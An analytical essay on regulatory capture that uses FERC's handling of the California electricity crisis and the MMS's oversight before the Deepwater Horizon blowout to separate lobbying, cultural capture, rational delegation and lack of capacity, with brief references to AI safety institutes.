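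Information capture also overlaps with lobbying, so it is a poor example of influence without lobbying. Wagner applies the term both to companies that overwhelm an agency by accident and to those that do it on purpose. A company with cautious lawyers may file everything without meaning to overwhelm anyone. In 2001, by contrast, the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) told electricity sellers in California to justify any price above a certain level, and the sellers responded by sending it thousands of pages of transaction records a day. Her account also includes private meetings before a rule is proposed and threats to sue afterwards, which are clearly forms of pressure.

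The legal part of the mechanism applies to agencies that write binding rules, as the MMS did. The AI institutes have no comparable duty to answer every comment. A developer could still overwhelm the institutes' testers with documents, but the testers would be freer to leave most of them unread.

### Officials who misread what they are given

Better information helps officials only if they understand it. Rilinger's *Who captures whom?* distinguishes information problems, in which officials would recognise the trouble if someone pointed it out, from worldview problems, in which they receive the evidence but misunderstand it.

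Rilinger studied FERC's oversight of California's new electricity markets between 1998 and 2001. From April 2000 sellers could often drive up prices by holding back supply, and economists later attributed at least 59 per cent of that summer's price increases to this market power. Until early 2001, FERC blamed a shortage of generating capacity. Most earlier writers blamed Enron and other sellers for misleading FERC. But Rilinger found that California's market monitors had sent FERC two reports in 1998, with full data, that traced sudden price rises to the sellers' market power. FERC considered the reports and ruled that the companies met its standard.

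The standard itself was unsuitable. FERC judged market power mainly by market concentration, which it calculated by squaring each seller's share, adding the squares and multiplying by 10,000. A monopoly scores 10,000, and ten equal sellers score 1,000. But electricity supply has to match demand from moment to moment, and customers at the time could not see prices change, so they did not cut back. Suppose each of the ten sellers can supply 100 megawatts. When customers need 850, any one seller can hold back without effect, because the other nine can supply 900. When customers need 950, the grid operator needs all ten, and each can charge what it likes, even though the score is still 1,000.

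Rilinger traces this mistake to a legal fiction called the contract path, which treats power as though it travelled in a straight line from seller to buyer. The fiction encouraged FERC's lawyers to think of electricity as an ordinary good traded in a particular place. The utilities had invented it for their own accounting, and in the 1980s they pressed FERC to adopt it because it gave them an advantage over independent producers. By 2000 the same utilities were buying their power from others, and the high prices drove some into bankruptcy.

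Anyone who had studied only FERC's contacts during the crisis would have blamed the wrong companies. An industry standard that a regulator adopts as its own rule could likewise have effects long after the people who chose it have left. Hiring experts does little good if the people who make the decisions don't listen to them. FERC's economists knew the test was flawed, and two of them published an article in 1999 explaining that even small producers could gain market power. But only about ten people in their office worked on electricity, and the commissioners relied on lawyers.

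Other explanations also fit parts of this story. FERC kept the contract path partly because it was familiar and cheap to administer, which resembles rational delegation. In 2002 congressional auditors found a lack of capacity at FERC, which had too few staff who understood competitive energy markets.

### Does capture require intent?

Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, reserve the term "capture" for regulation that moves repeatedly away from the public interest and towards the industry's "by the intent and action of the industry itself". They ask anyone who alleges capture to define the public interest clearly enough that others could prove the definition wrong, and to show that policy shifted from that interest towards the industry's. They also ask the accuser to show that the industry intended the shift and acted effectively enough to have plausibly caused a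 good part of it.

Scholars have often accepted weak evidence of capture. In 1892 the railroad lawyer Richard Olney advised a railroad president not to seek the repeal of the law behind the new Interstate Commerce Commission. He wrote that such a commission, as it got older, would come to take "the business and railroad view of things". Writers have since quoted the letter as evidence of capture, but it proves only that one interested observer expected capture to happen.

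Carpenter and Moss apply the same standard to cultural capture, counting a change in officials' outlook only if it harms the public and firms deliberately brought it about. Their definition therefore excludes dependence that industry did nothing to encourage. An official who approves a dangerous well design because she does not understand it lacks competence. If she adopts an API standard because she has nothing better, she may be deferring rationally, as the agency does in McCarty's model. Writers on cultural capture disagree about whether industry must intend it. A 2021 ProMarket article describes it as socialisation that the industry brings about on purpose, whereas Broulík, summarising Kwak, says it may arise without officials or even the industry being aware of it.

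Wallach calls Carpenter and Moss's definition "exceptionally demanding", and Carpenter and Moss admit that it may cause researchers to miss some real cases. They think the Civil Aeronautics Board, which once controlled which airlines could fly which routes, comes closest among US agencies to meeting it. But even there, they find proof of the industry's role elusive. If this case doesn't clearly meet the definition, the definition will rarely help researchers distinguish captured agencies from others.

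The public interest is also hard to define. Carpenter suggests in ProMarket that researchers look to the laws Congress has passed. Those laws give no clear answer for the MMS, which had to promote drilling as well as keep it safe. Wallach reports that the political scientist Christopher Carrigan found broad public support for the priority the agency gave to energy production. The problem is sharper for the US AI institute, whose mandate includes serving as industry's main contact in government, so if it favours developers, it may be doing what its political superiors asked.

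Shapiro (2012), in *The Complexity of Regulatory Capture*, would presume capture whenever an agency consistently adopts the policies that regulated companies prefer, unless the agency can show that it could do no better. He reasons that most regulatory laws aim at as much protection as is reasonable, while companies usually want less. He regards the MMS as a clear case. His presumption is easier to apply, but it would also apply to an agency that defers for good reasons or faces companies with the better argument. Accusations from the losing side do not establish capture either. Yackee (2022), in *Regulatory Capture's Self-Serving Application*, a study of 41 regulations and guidance documents from the US drug regulator, argues that winners and losers of a dispute over a rule use the word "capture" differently.

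Kwak accepts that cultural capture may not meet the strict definition of capture, but argues that it can produce the same industry-friendly rules and that a government which guards only against bribes and similar inducements will do nothing to prevent it. Wagner likewise says that information capture has the same result as the older kind. The remedies, however, are different. Limits on gifts and later employment address material reward. Against cultural capture, Kwak suggests recruiting officials from more varied backgrounds, giving consumer groups a formal role and appointing internal devil's advocates. Wagner wants limits on what companies can file. None of these would do much for an agency whose problem is too few engineers. The cause therefore matters more than the name, since a government that gets the cause wrong will probably choose a remedy that does not work.

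### Telling the explanations apart

Lobbying, cultural capture, rational delegation and lack of capacity can all produce the same lenient rule. But each should leave different evidence inside the agency, and different changes should affect the rule, depending on its cause.

| Explanation | What the agency's files and staff would reveal | What would make decisions stricter |
|---|---|---|
| Lobbying | Staff recommend a strict decision, and their superiors weaken it after meetings, calls or threats | Less pressure; knowledge alone changes little |
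| Cultural capture | Staff sincerely favour the industry's view and check its claims less closely than they check other people's | Officials with equal knowledge but fewer ties to the industry |
| Rational delegation | Staff know that the industry's advice is slanted and can explain why they accept it | Cheaper independent expertise, or evidence that the industry's interests have moved further from the public's |
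| Lack of capacity | Unread filings, long delays and mistakes, including mistakes that cost companies money | More staff, time and training |

The outcome when an agency does nothing is especially useful for judging the role of limited capacity. An overworked office will help the industry without meaning to if plans take effect unless officials object, but it will delay companies that have to wait for permission. Companies needed the MMS's approval to drill, so overload alone should have led to delay. If officials quickly approved applications they had no time to read, they also had another reason, such as trust in the applicants or an order to keep drilling moving.

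Such an order might come from elected leaders rather than from industry. Wallach describes a study of US mine safety by Sanford Gordon and Catherine Hafer, who argue that the regulator responded to changes in the political climate and went easier on companies under some administrations. If leniency changes with the president while the staff and their friendships stay the same, politics is the more likely cause.

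Cultural capture and rational delegation are the hardest to tell apart because in both cases officials accept the industry's advice willingly and can give reasons for it. Files may not record why an official trusted a source, so researchers may need interviews or long observation. *Regulatory capture's third face of power* (Li, 2023) uses ethnographic fieldwork to study capture in the digital trade provisions of international agreements. An experimenter could also give officials the same technical claim, telling some that it came from a company and others that it came from a university with no stake in the answer. Officials who delegate rationally should discount the claim when it comes from the company, while those who identify with the industry may trust it just as much or more.

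Another test is how a regulator responds to bad news about a company. A regulator that has delegated rationally should take decisions back once it learns that the company's judgement is worse, or its interests further from the public's, than it had thought. Officials who identify with the company are more likely to explain the news away. A near miss that only the company and the regulator know about is a better test than a disaster, because public anger after a disaster forces almost any regulator to become stricter.

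## What accident inquiries found in the oil regulator's rules

After the Deepwater Horizon disaster, outside investigators read the MMS's permits and questioned its engineers. The most detailed account is the *Chief Counsel's Report* (2011) of the National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill, which the Commission's lawyers wrote to accompany its main report. For some decisions, the record shows what an official knew, what the company had asked for and how long the official took to agree. Readers can then ask whether lobbying or a lack of knowledge explains each of those decisions.

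### How an industry standard becomes law

An agency can make a privately written standard binding by citing it in a regulation. This is called incorporation by reference. US agencies have to publish their rules in the Federal Register, the government's official journal, but this method lets them cite a document that someone else has published instead of reprinting it. When the Minerals Management Service issued one such rule, it explained that the cited document then has "the force and effect of law".

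The API's Recommended Practice 53, for example, advised companies to take a blowout preventer apart and inspect it every three to five years, which was also the manufacturer's advice. The MMS made this advice legally binding by citing it in its regulations, so the agency didn't need its own engineers to work out how quickly the parts wear.

The agency still had to check that companies obeyed its rules. The last certificates for the main parts of the Deepwater Horizon's blowout preventer dated from December 2000, and BP's own audit in September 2009 had noted overdue parts. The MMS inspected the rig on 1 April 2010 but did not mention the problem, according to the *Chief Counsel's Report*. Checking the date on a certificate takes no special knowledge, so the industry's greater expertise is a poor explanation for this lapse. The lapse may not have contributed to the accident, since gCaptain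 reports that a later study did not blame poor maintenance for the device's failure.

Strict regulators also borrow standards. Norway's Petroleum Safety Authority has few detailed rules of its own and relies mainly on international codes and national standards, which industry and regulators review together. But it also carries out unannounced audits, using both its own staff and experts from an independent research organisation. If it decides a company lacks the expertise to carry out a drilling plan, it withholds consent. The National Academy of Engineering and National Research Council, which describe this system, thought parts of it could serve as a model for the United States.

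### The nineteen-year wait for a safety-management rule

A safety-management rule, unlike the MMS's prescriptive rules, requires each company to identify the hazards of its own operations and document how it will control them. The company makes the detailed decisions, then has to show the regulator that it has made them and is keeping to them. Britain adopted this approach after explosions on the Piper Alpha platform killed 167 people in 1988.

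The Minerals Management Service (MMS) proposed a programme of this kind in July 1991. Offshore companies asked for a chance to develop the programme themselves and adopt it voluntarily, according to the agency's *MMS Needs More Data to Assess Safety and Environmental Management Program*. In a notice, the MMS (1994) reported that several companies suggested it wait for the API to finish a recommended practice before deciding, and that some wanted it to set safety goals rather than issue regulations. These requests were lobbying, although the companies made them openly and the MMS published them.

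The MMS then joined the API subcommittee that was writing the practice. Oil & Gas Journal's *New slant on safety* describes the agency as refining its own concept with an industry committee under the API's sponsorship. The API published the result, Recommended Practice 75, in May 1993. It did not cover drilling rigs, but the MMS said it broadly matched what the agency had in mind. The agency may have chosen this arrangement because it lacked the companies' knowledge of how their crews operated, which it needed to produce something workable. The arrangement also let the industry write the first draft of a text that might later become binding on it.

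The MMS next promised not to make any rules on the subject for two years while it monitored the voluntary programme. Later it said it needed more information to decide whether to let the voluntary approach continue, and postponed the decision until mid-1997. The agency lacked evidence about whether a voluntary scheme worked, which is a different kind of ignorance from the one in the formal models, and it treated this as a reason to wait. Delay over a new rule, unlike delay over a permit, leaves companies free to carry on as before, so even officials with no leaning towards the industry would have helped it by waiting for better data.

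In the following decade the opposition was plainer. *Changing Business as Usual*, a chapter of the National Commission's main report (2011), describes the API as leading a effort of several years to persuade the MMS not to make safety-management systems compulsory. Many companies in the Gulf already used such systems in the North Sea and Canada, so they could hardly have claimed not to know how to run them. The political climate also favoured the API. In May 2001 a White House energy task force, which had met privately with oil and gas executives, praised the industry's offshore environmental record and complained that regulations were causing delays. MMS officials who wanted a compulsory system may have had little support from above.

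The API also opposed changes to the incident-reporting rule that the Commission thought would have helped to identify safety risks. Here lobbying helped to keep the regulator ignorant, so the two explanations overlap. However, the MMS did not make full use of the reports it had. Companies in the Gulf reported 79 losses of well control between 1996 and 2009, but the agency's last analysis of offshore incidents covered 2000.

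In 2009 the MMS proposed a compulsory rule. Its temporary successor, the Bureau of Ocean Energy Management, Regulation and Enforcement (BOEMRE), issued the final version on 15 October 2010, six months after the blowout. The rule made the API's 2004 edition of Recommended Practice 75 mandatory by incorporating it by reference (BOEMRE 2010). The blowout made such a rule much harder to oppose, but officials did not learn from it how to write one, since they used a text that had been available for years. Lobbying and politics therefore explain the delay better than missing expertise does, though missing expertise may explain why the agency adopted the industry's text rather than writing its own.

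It is unclear whether an earlier rule would have prevented the blowout. The Commission points out that from 2004 to 2009 offshore workers died at more than four times the rate per hour worked in US waters as in European waters, although many of the same companies operated in both. But death rates are a weak guide to the risk of a blowout. According to the Commission's own history of BP, the company had reduced its injury rate while neglecting the hazards that cause explosions, and 15 people died at its Texas City refinery in 2005. Australia already had a system of the kind the MMS had proposed, but in August 2009 the cement seal failed in the Montara well off its northern coast, and the well leaked for ten weeks.

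### The studies of shear rams

The blowout preventer's last resort is the blind shear ram, a pair of blades that close across the well, cut the drill pipe and seal the hole. As companies moved into deeper water, they needed thicker and tougher pipe, which is harder to cut. The Minerals Management Service (MMS) hired a consultancy, WEST Engineering Services, to find out whether a rig's equipment could cut the pipe the rig would use, under the most demanding conditions expected. WEST completed this first study in December 2002, according to the MMS's *Review of Shear Ram Capabilities* (2004).

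WEST Engineering Services examined the newest generation of rigs and reported "a grim picture" of the chances that the rams would work in an emergency. Companies could fit boosters or raise the pressure that drives the blades, but they often had no evidence that the rams on their rigs would cut the pipe. The consultants also criticised Specification 16A, the API's standard for blowout preventers, because the pipe it specified for testing was unlike the pipe on the latest rigs. A device could therefore meet the standard and still fail in use.

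gCaptain reports that only three of 14 newly built rigs had preventers that could cut and seal the pipe at the water pressure expected at their maximum depth. It dates this result to 2004, although the sample of new rigs fits the 2002 study better. The other 11 rigs did not necessarily fail a test, because many companies had chosen not to run one. Those companies may not have known whether their preventers would work at that depth, in which case an MMS engineer who asked them would have learned little.

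The agency commissioned a further study, WEST Engineering Services' *Shear Ram Capabilities Study* (2004). The consultants compared manufacturers' test methods and results, reviewed equipment failures and made recommendations, according to the Minerals Management Service's *Evaluation of Sheer Ram Capabilities*.

In February 2003, between the two studies, the Minerals Management Service (MMS) revised its drilling regulations. Its *Oil and Gas and Sulphur Operations in the Outer Continental Shelf* (2003) added some requirements and removed others that the agency considered too prescriptive. Under one provision, the agency asked applicants for information showing that their blind shear rams could cut the drill pipe in the hole. Such a rule is useful only if someone examines what applicants send, and MMS staff told the Commission's lawyers that they rarely questioned statements in permit applications.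 After the second study, the agency required no changes or remedy, according to The Denver Post's *Tracking down Minerals Management Service's dysfunctional history of drilling oversight* (2010).

This episode comes close to testing what happens when officials gain independent knowledge but little else changes. The MMS paid for an outside analysis, received a clear warning and did little more than ask companies for information, so a simple lack of knowledge does not explain its inaction. The warning may never have reached the engineers who reviewed permits, much as the economists at FERC, the US energy regulator, failed to persuade the lawyers and commissioners above them. Officials may also have believed in the device as firmly as the industry did. The National Academy of Engineering and National Research Council conclude that both misplaced their trust in it despite numerous warnings. In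 their chapter on the device, they also find that neither responded properly to earlier accidents.

After the blowout, Cameron defended the preventer it had made for the Deepwater Horizon by saying that it had met industry standards. WEST had warned more than seven years earlier that meeting the API's specification did not guarantee safety. A stronger ram would probably not have saved the 11 people who died. The *Chief Counsel's Report* explains that oil and gas had already passed the preventer and were rushing up towards the rig by the time the crew activated it. But a ram that sealed the well might have prevented most of the spill.

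### What the MMS checked at Macondo

One engineer reviewed several hundred drilling permits a year for the MMS's New Orleans district, which handled at least a quarter of all drilling permits in the Gulf. This engineer approved BP's first application for Macondo and later changes to it. Most rules were the same for shallow and deep wells. BP had to submit charts of the pressures it expected underground, but staff did not review the figures. Nobody the Commission's lawyers interviewed knew of the agency ever rejecting an application because its predictions looked doubtful.

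The rules on cement were vague. A company had to state the type and amount it would use, and the cement had to control the pressure and fluids in the rock. No rule required BP to test the cement mix or report the results, and none mentioned foamed cement, the gas-filled mix that BP used at Macondo. This mix had been unstable in some of Halliburton's laboratory tests. BP had the results of a failed test from February, but its engineers did not review them. If BP had been required to report test results, the MMS would have received a failed test too, though an official with several hundred permits to process might also have missed it.

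MMS staff routinely enforced only one cement rule, which required cement to reach at least 500 feet above the highest layer containing oil or gas. BP's applications gave the height of the cement but not the height of that layer. The MMS could hardly tell whether BP was complying without both figures, yet it approved the applications.

No rule required a negative-pressure test, which checks whether the cement at the bottom of the well is holding. The crew lowers the pressure inside the well below that of the surrounding rock, then watches for fluid coming in. The companies and the industry experts the lawyers consulted all agreed that a well like Macondo needed this test. BP told the MMS that it would do one, and did it on the day of the blowout. The results clearly showed that oil and gas were leaking in, but BP's supervisors on the rig accepted an implausible explanation from the drilling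 crew and continued the job.

The gap in the rules did not prevent the test, but it left the company to interpret the results alone. The National Academy of Engineering and National Research Council suggest that the leak might have been discovered if a regulator had been required to review the data before work continued. That review would have needed an official who could interpret the data, which neither BP nor Transocean had formally trained its own staff to do. The MMS also might not have found a good industry procedure to adopt. When the government began to require the test after the blowout, the Commission's lawyers hoped that companies would respond by establishing best practices. An agency that takes its standards from industry will tend to have no rule where industry has not settled on a standard.

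The clearest case of an official deferring to a company came on 16 April, four days before the blowout. The rules required a company leaving a well for later production to set a cement plug no more than 1,000 feet below the sea floor. BP asked to set it at 3,000 feet. It explained in 40 words that a shallower plug might damage the area where it planned to install a lockdown sleeve, a device that holds the top of the steel pipe in place. The MMS approved the request in less than 90 minutes.

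The official who approved the exception had spoken to BP and accepted that the sleeve required a deep plug. He thought it was a good idea to install the sleeve at that stage but admitted that he had no training or expertise in the procedure. The regulations allowed an exception only if the alternative was at least as safe as the normal method. The National Commission found it unclear what, if anything, he did to check this.

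The depth of the plug mattered because BP intended to set it in seawater. The crew first had to replace the heavy mud with seawater down to that depth, which removed much of the weight holding back the oil and gas. This left the cement at the bottom as the only barrier inside the well. Neither the official nor the regulations addressed whether BP could have set the plug in mud or added another barrier first.

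Nothing in the lawyers' account suggests that BP pressured this official. He accepted a plausible explanation that he was not equipped to judge, and his mistake favoured the company. This is the best evidence from Macondo that a company's greater expertise can bias a regulator's decision without improper influence. It is not conclusive, because an expert with the same workload might also have asked too few questions.

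In several instances, other MMS staff recognised risks in BP's well design, or advantages in features that BP had left out, but did not suggest changes. They said their job was to check compliance with specific rules. One said that if he recommended a design and it caused problems, he might be held responsible. More training would not have removed that worry, which resembles the fear of criticism in Leaver's model of officials who avoid complaints.

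Some mistakes took no expertise to catch. On 14 and 15 April BP filed three applications that gave the volume of cement for the final section of pipe as 150 cubic feet, or about 26 barrels. BP planned to pump 60 barrels, and 26 would have been far too little to meet the MMS's rule on cement height. The MMS approved all three applications. The error had no consequences, but it suggests that nobody compared the numbers, which points to haste or overwork.

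The MMS did sometimes refuse BP's requests, as in March, when it rejected one to delay a test of the blowout preventer. On other occasions it let BP test parts of the preventer at lower pressures than the regulations normally required. Staff described such exemptions for deepwater wells as routine, and the *Chief Counsel's Report* notes that the lower pressures were consistent with industry practice. The exemptions may have been reasonable, but when an agency regularly adjusts its rules to match what companies already do, the rules no longer provide an independent check.

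### The API as lobbyist and standard-setter

The Commission accepted that the API had long-standing technical expertise, but objected that it also resisted regulations that would raise companies' costs, including ones that regulators believed would make drilling safer. Industry officials told the Commission that the API's safety standards increasingly reflected the "lowest common denominator", a level that almost every operator could easily reach. The Commission concluded that the weaknesses in these standards had undermined the whole federal regulatory system, because the Interior Department relied on them for its own rules.

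This criticism combines two problems. The API both lobbies for the industry and sets its standards, and it decides by consensus. A standard that nearly all members must accept is likely to require little of the weakest members, even without any lobbying. The Commission wanted the industry to set up a safety institute separate from the API. This would address the conflict between lobbying and setting standards, but the institute could still produce weak standards if it needed every company's agreement.

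The evidence that the standards declined is also thin. It consists of statements by people in the industry, some of whom may have wanted stricter rules for their competitors. Shell, for instance, had voluntarily adopted the British approach to safety management in the United States and was promoting it to the rest of the industry.

The Commission called the API's Recommended Practice 75 "a reasonable starting point" for the safety institute's own standards, and the National Academies' committee praised the government for making it compulsory. The API could evidently write a useful standard. The stronger criticism is that it long resisted making companies follow one.

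The Commission's favourite counterexample, the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), depends on its industry even more than the MMS did. US electricity companies founded INPO after the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. The companies fund it, their chief executives dominate its board, and in 2010 about 60 of its 400 employees were on long-term loan from the companies. Yet when INPO's inspectors found workers asleep at the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania, it criticised the plant's owner so harshly that several top executives eventually lost their jobs.

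INPO matches industry salaries, so it can hire people who know as much as those they inspect. The Commission doubted that a government agency could ever do the same. INPO's member companies also have strong reasons to want strict inspections, because a serious accident at one plant threatens them all and their insurer charges less for plants with good ratings. The federal nuclear regulator can shut a plant down if INPO's criticism is not enough, as it did at Peach Bottom.

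If the Commission is right about INPO, a body can take its staff and knowledge from industry and still be strict, as long as the companies gain from strictness. But the Union of Concerned Scientists, a US advocacy group, has questioned whether an industry-funded body can be impartial. Nuclear plants are also easier to compare than oil wells, because there are fewer of them and they use a few known designs.

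### Judging a regulator from one disaster

The National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill had six months to investigate and could not compel witnesses to testify or companies to produce documents. Halliburton refused to hand over papers on its internal procedures, and experts were still examining the blowout preventer when the Commission reported. The lawyers said MMS staff spoke candidly, but the staff were explaining their decisions after 11 people had died, so they had good reason to remember a safety argument for what they had approved.

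Hindsight also affects which gaps in the rules look important. The lawyers first identified what had gone wrong at Macondo and then looked for regulations that addressed it. This method would make almost any set of rules look deficient, because any accident it examines is one the rules failed to prevent. Before April 2010, a requirement for negative-pressure tests was one of many possible additions, and the agency had to choose among them with a small staff.

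None of the inquiries compared Macondo with wells that did not blow out, which would be a fairer test. The New Orleans district approved hundreds of applications a year, and researchers could examine how long it took to review them, how often it granted exceptions and what reasons companies gave. If a 90-minute approval was normal, the MMS was taking the same risk at many wells and was usually lucky. Otherwise, something about BP or this request needs explaining.

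The Chemical Safety Board's *Drilling Rig Explosion and Fire at the Macondo Well* (2016), published six years after the blowout, called for more robust and proactive US offshore regulations, much as the earlier inquiries had. This agreement is weaker evidence than it might seem, because all the inquiries studied the same accident and the National Academies' committee relied partly on the Commission's findings about the MMS's rules and staff.

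## What surveys, interviews and personnel records showed about the oil regulator's staff

In the summer of 2010 the Interior Department asked the regulator's offshore staff how they did their jobs and examined inspection and personnel records. This review covered the offshore staff as a whole, whereas the Macondo inquiries traced a few decisions about a single well. It therefore gives a fuller picture of where officials got their knowledge and what happened when they cited a company for a violation.

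### How the review worked

The Outer Continental Shelf Safety Oversight Board consisted of three senior Interior officials, including Mary Kendall, the department's acting Inspector General. Its investigators interviewed more than 140 employees, read more than 2,000 documents and ran two online surveys within nine weeks. One survey went to 199 people who worked on inspections, enforcement and accident investigations, and 126 replied. The other went to 193 people, mainly in environmental review, and 108 replied. The Board reported on 1 September. *A New Horizon* (2010), published in December by the Interior Department's Office of Inspector General, gave a longer account of the same interviews and surveys, so the two reports do not independently confirm each other.

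These employees, like the engineers whom the Commission's lawyers questioned, were answering after a disaster, and Salazar abolished their agency while the investigators were still at work. They had good reason to blame short staffing and poor management rather than their own judgement. About two in five of those surveyed did not reply, and they may have been more content than the others or more afraid to speak. The numbers are also small. The survey found that 42 per cent of inspectors thought headquarters gave them too little direction and support, but the agency had only 61 inspectors, so that was at most about 26 people.

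The Office of Inspector General calls its findings "indicators of areas that may warrant further review". Some of its wording makes the replies sound more negative than they were. Just over half of the inspectors who replied thought the inspection programme worked effectively. The office wrote that the rest "could not say" so, but they apparently include people who chose "neutral".

Staff can report reliably on what they experienced, such as whether anyone had tested their knowledge or who had explained a machine to them, but much less reliably on their own bias. A questionnaire would probably miss cultural capture, because an official who trusts a company too much does not realise it.

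### Permits and exceptions

The Office of Inspector General traces the sharp rise in the New Orleans district's applications to modify wells to the hurricanes of 2004 and 2005. Companies had to repair or abandon damaged wells. They may also have begun plugging intact wells in case of future storms, since plugging an intact well cost about $100,000 and dealing with a damaged one cost at least $10 million. By 2010 the district was receiving ten more applications a week than it could process. The engineer who handled most of them estimated a backlog of 400, about two months' work, and was too busy to attend training, so overwork was helping to perpetuate the gap in expertise.

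Such delays suggest a lack of capacity, though closer checks after the blowout caused some of the delay. The investigators found no evidence that overwork had led to improper approvals.

The investigators were more critical of "departures", the agency's term for permission not to follow a rule. Of the 3,370 drilling permits that the Gulf region had approved since 2005, 675 included at least one departure, so the one BP obtained for its cement plug at Macondo was not unusual. The investigators examined several departures and found that companies had left out the justification the rules required. Some departures let companies test their blind shear rams every 14 days instead of every 7, and the investigators could not tell whether this was necessary or just convenient. They accepted other departures because these followed API standards, which means the department's own watchdog judged the agency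 partly by the industry's standards.

Engineers also told the Safety Oversight Board that some companies phoned one district office after another until one approved their request, which the Board called "engineer shopping". In one case, during the suspension of drilling after the blowout, an engineer in New Orleans told a company to wait for permission to depart from a rule. The company got approval from the Houma office instead and carried on even after New Orleans refused again. The agency shut the facility down the next day. Engineers on call at night were especially vulnerable because the agency barred them from opening the permit database at home.

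This kind of shopping can turn honest mistakes into a bias towards industry. Suppose that engineers who lack the time or knowledge to examine a doubtful request approve it 20 per cent of the time. If a company can try all five Gulf districts, and the engineers decide independently, it will get approval 67 per cent of the time, even though none of them favours it. Nobody counted how often companies did this, so the size of the effect at the MMS is unknown.

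Some environmental staff said that managers had changed or played down their findings about a project's likely effects to speed up its approval. Some employees' bonuses reportedly depended on meeting deadlines for leasing and development. If these accounts are right, the agency already had the relevant expertise and its managers overrode it, so hiring more scientists would not have helped.

### What inspectors knew and who taught them

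The agency had no formal training course or examination for inspectors. Recruits learned from experienced colleagues and began working alone after two months to two and a half years, depending on the office. The Bureau of Land Management, which oversees drilling on federal land, gave its inspectors more than a year of training, followed by an examination. One offshore inspector who took this training in 2008 reported learning more in that year than in nine years at the MMS.

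Only 39 per cent of inspectors thought they had received enough training, and companies provided much of the training they had. Some inspectors said they relied on industry representatives to explain the technology at the facilities they inspected. Others complained that industry courses taught them how operators "want it, instead of how it should be". These accounts are the most direct evidence that the MMS depended on companies for knowledge, and the inspectors had little to gain by admitting it. But the complaint about courses shows that some inspectors knew the teaching was slanted and could allow for that, as the regulator does in the formal models.

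The Safety Oversight Board similarly doubted that the agency had enough rule-writing engineers who could vet the API's standards before it adopted them. The regulations cited fewer than 80 of about 240 API standards on exploration and development, but that count doesn't show how well the agency chose among them.

Other weaknesses had little to do with expertise. In the Gulf less than 3 per cent of inspections were unannounced, compared with 92 per cent in the Pacific region. Coast Guard security rules required a day's notice at some Gulf facilities, and helicopter pilots had to call before landing. Inspectors in the Gulf worked alone on 41 per cent of their visits in 2009. Most of those interviewed thought that pairs would resist pressure better and depend less on company staff to observe safety tests. Yet inspectors in the Pacific, where the programme was better organised, worked alone on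 86 per cent of visits, so inspection statistics are needed to establish whether pairs are stricter.

Most of the inspectors interviewed said companies often pressed them to report fewer violations. Workers might say "there goes my bonus", or that their wife was ill and they would lose their job. One new inspector cited several violations on his first day on a platform, and the company called to complain about his "rude and unprofessional behavior" before he got back to the office. Companies could also ask a district manager to cancel a citation, and some inspectors thought managers gave the companies the benefit of the doubt. A third of inspectors said district managers did not support them enough.

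This pressure was more effective because inspectors knew too little. The Board found that they did not always have the training and equipment to defend their citations. A manager can easily overrule an inspector who suspects that a valve is unsafe but cannot explain why. Better training at the MMS might therefore have made inspectors stricter partly by helping them withstand lobbying, so it is hard to say how much leniency came from ignorance alone.

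Local habits may also have mattered. In 2009 inspectors from the Lake Jackson office in Texas found at least one violation on 38 per cent of their visits, compared with 15 to 18 per cent for the four Louisiana offices. All five offices enforced the same regulations, and none had a certification programme. Staff told the Office of Inspector General that the social environment in some offices discouraged citations, though the Texas platforms may simply have been in worse condition.

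### Pay, turnover and recruits from industry

At a June 2010 hearing, published as the House Committee on Natural Resources' *The Deepwater Horizon Incident* (2010), Kendall said that the MMS had trouble recruiting inspectors because industry tended to offer considerably higher wages and bonuses. Frank Rusco of the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, said that inspector turnover at four offshore district offices ranged from 27 to 44 per cent between 2004 and 2008. A consultancy had told the MMS in 2007 that the agency's staffing had fallen by 36 per cent since 1983, while offshore oil production had risen by 185 per cent since 1982.

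The Pacific region had enough inspectors but was short of engineers. Its 2008 workforce plan listed six critical posts to fill, and most of the staff who reviewed permits were close to retirement. The remaining staff didn't have time to do enough of their own studies, so they relied on the companies' interpretations of the oil fields.

The agency's managers did not think the job of inspector was hard to fill, so they had excluded inspectors from a program that helps federal employees repay student loans. Kendall and the managers may both have been right. The MMS could probably find former oil workers along the Gulf coast who were willing to become inspectors, but it could not compete for the best-qualified people.

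The lack of training also helps to explain why the MMS recruited from the industry. The Safety Oversight Board reports that the agency had no programme to teach newcomers, so it looked for people who already had experience. This saved money on training but filled the agency's offices with people who had friends and former colleagues on the platforms. A lack of capacity can therefore create the conditions for cultural capture.

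### Gifts and friendships at Lake Charles

The Interior Department Office of Inspector General's *Island Operating Company, et. al* (2010) examined one of these offices, the Lake Charles district in Louisiana, after an anonymous letter in 2008 accused MMS employees of taking gifts from companies. Investigators interviewed 15 inspectors and supervisors there and read hundreds of emails and financial disclosure forms. The report came out a month after the blowout, but most of the conduct it described was several years old.

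Some of the staff's behavior was plain misconduct. Federal employees may not accept a gift worth more than $20, or gifts worth more than $50 in a year, from a company they regulate. Inspectors let companies pay for lunches, hunting and fishing trips, and places in shooting contests at about $100 each. Two of them flew to a college football game in Atlanta on a private plane with an offshore contractor's manager. Two employees also admitted using illegal drugs, which was serious but unrelated to dependence on industry.

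The practice declined sharply after January 2007, when the MMS dismissed Don Howard, a regional supervisor in New Orleans. Howard had accepted trips and other gifts worth about $6,700 from a drilling contractor. Apparently at the contractor's request, he then improperly issued a letter that seemed likely to help it collect $90 million in insurance. He later pleaded guilty to making a false statement about the gifts.

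Citations fell after the gifts stopped, from 2,723 across the whole agency in 2006 to 1,704 in 2008, according to the Office of Inspector General. If gifts had been the main reason for lenient inspections, citations should have risen. The comparison is crude, because the hurricanes of 2005 had damaged many facilities and the number of inspections may have changed, but it does not suggest that ending the gifts made inspectors stricter.

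Inspectors' friendships with company employees began before the gifts and continued after them. The district manager, Larry Williamson, told investigators, "Obviously, we're all oil industry." Almost all his inspectors had worked on the same platforms they now inspected, and many had known company employees since childhood. In a 2006 email, one inspector wrote that he accepted gifts from "good friends that I wouldn't write up anyway". He later denied ever neglecting his duties in return for a gift. Taken at face value, though, the email means that he wouldn't have written up these friends even if they had given him nothing, so a limit on gifts would not have changed that. Kendall's greatest concern was how easily inspectors moved between industry and government.

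The report offers a small piece of evidence on whether a job offer affects an inspector. Between October 2007 and May 2008, an inspector made 47 visits to platforms of the Island Operating Company, a contractor he had once worked for, and recorded 16 violations. In June 2008 he began negotiating to return to the company. He inspected its platforms four more times before he left the MMS, and found no violations.

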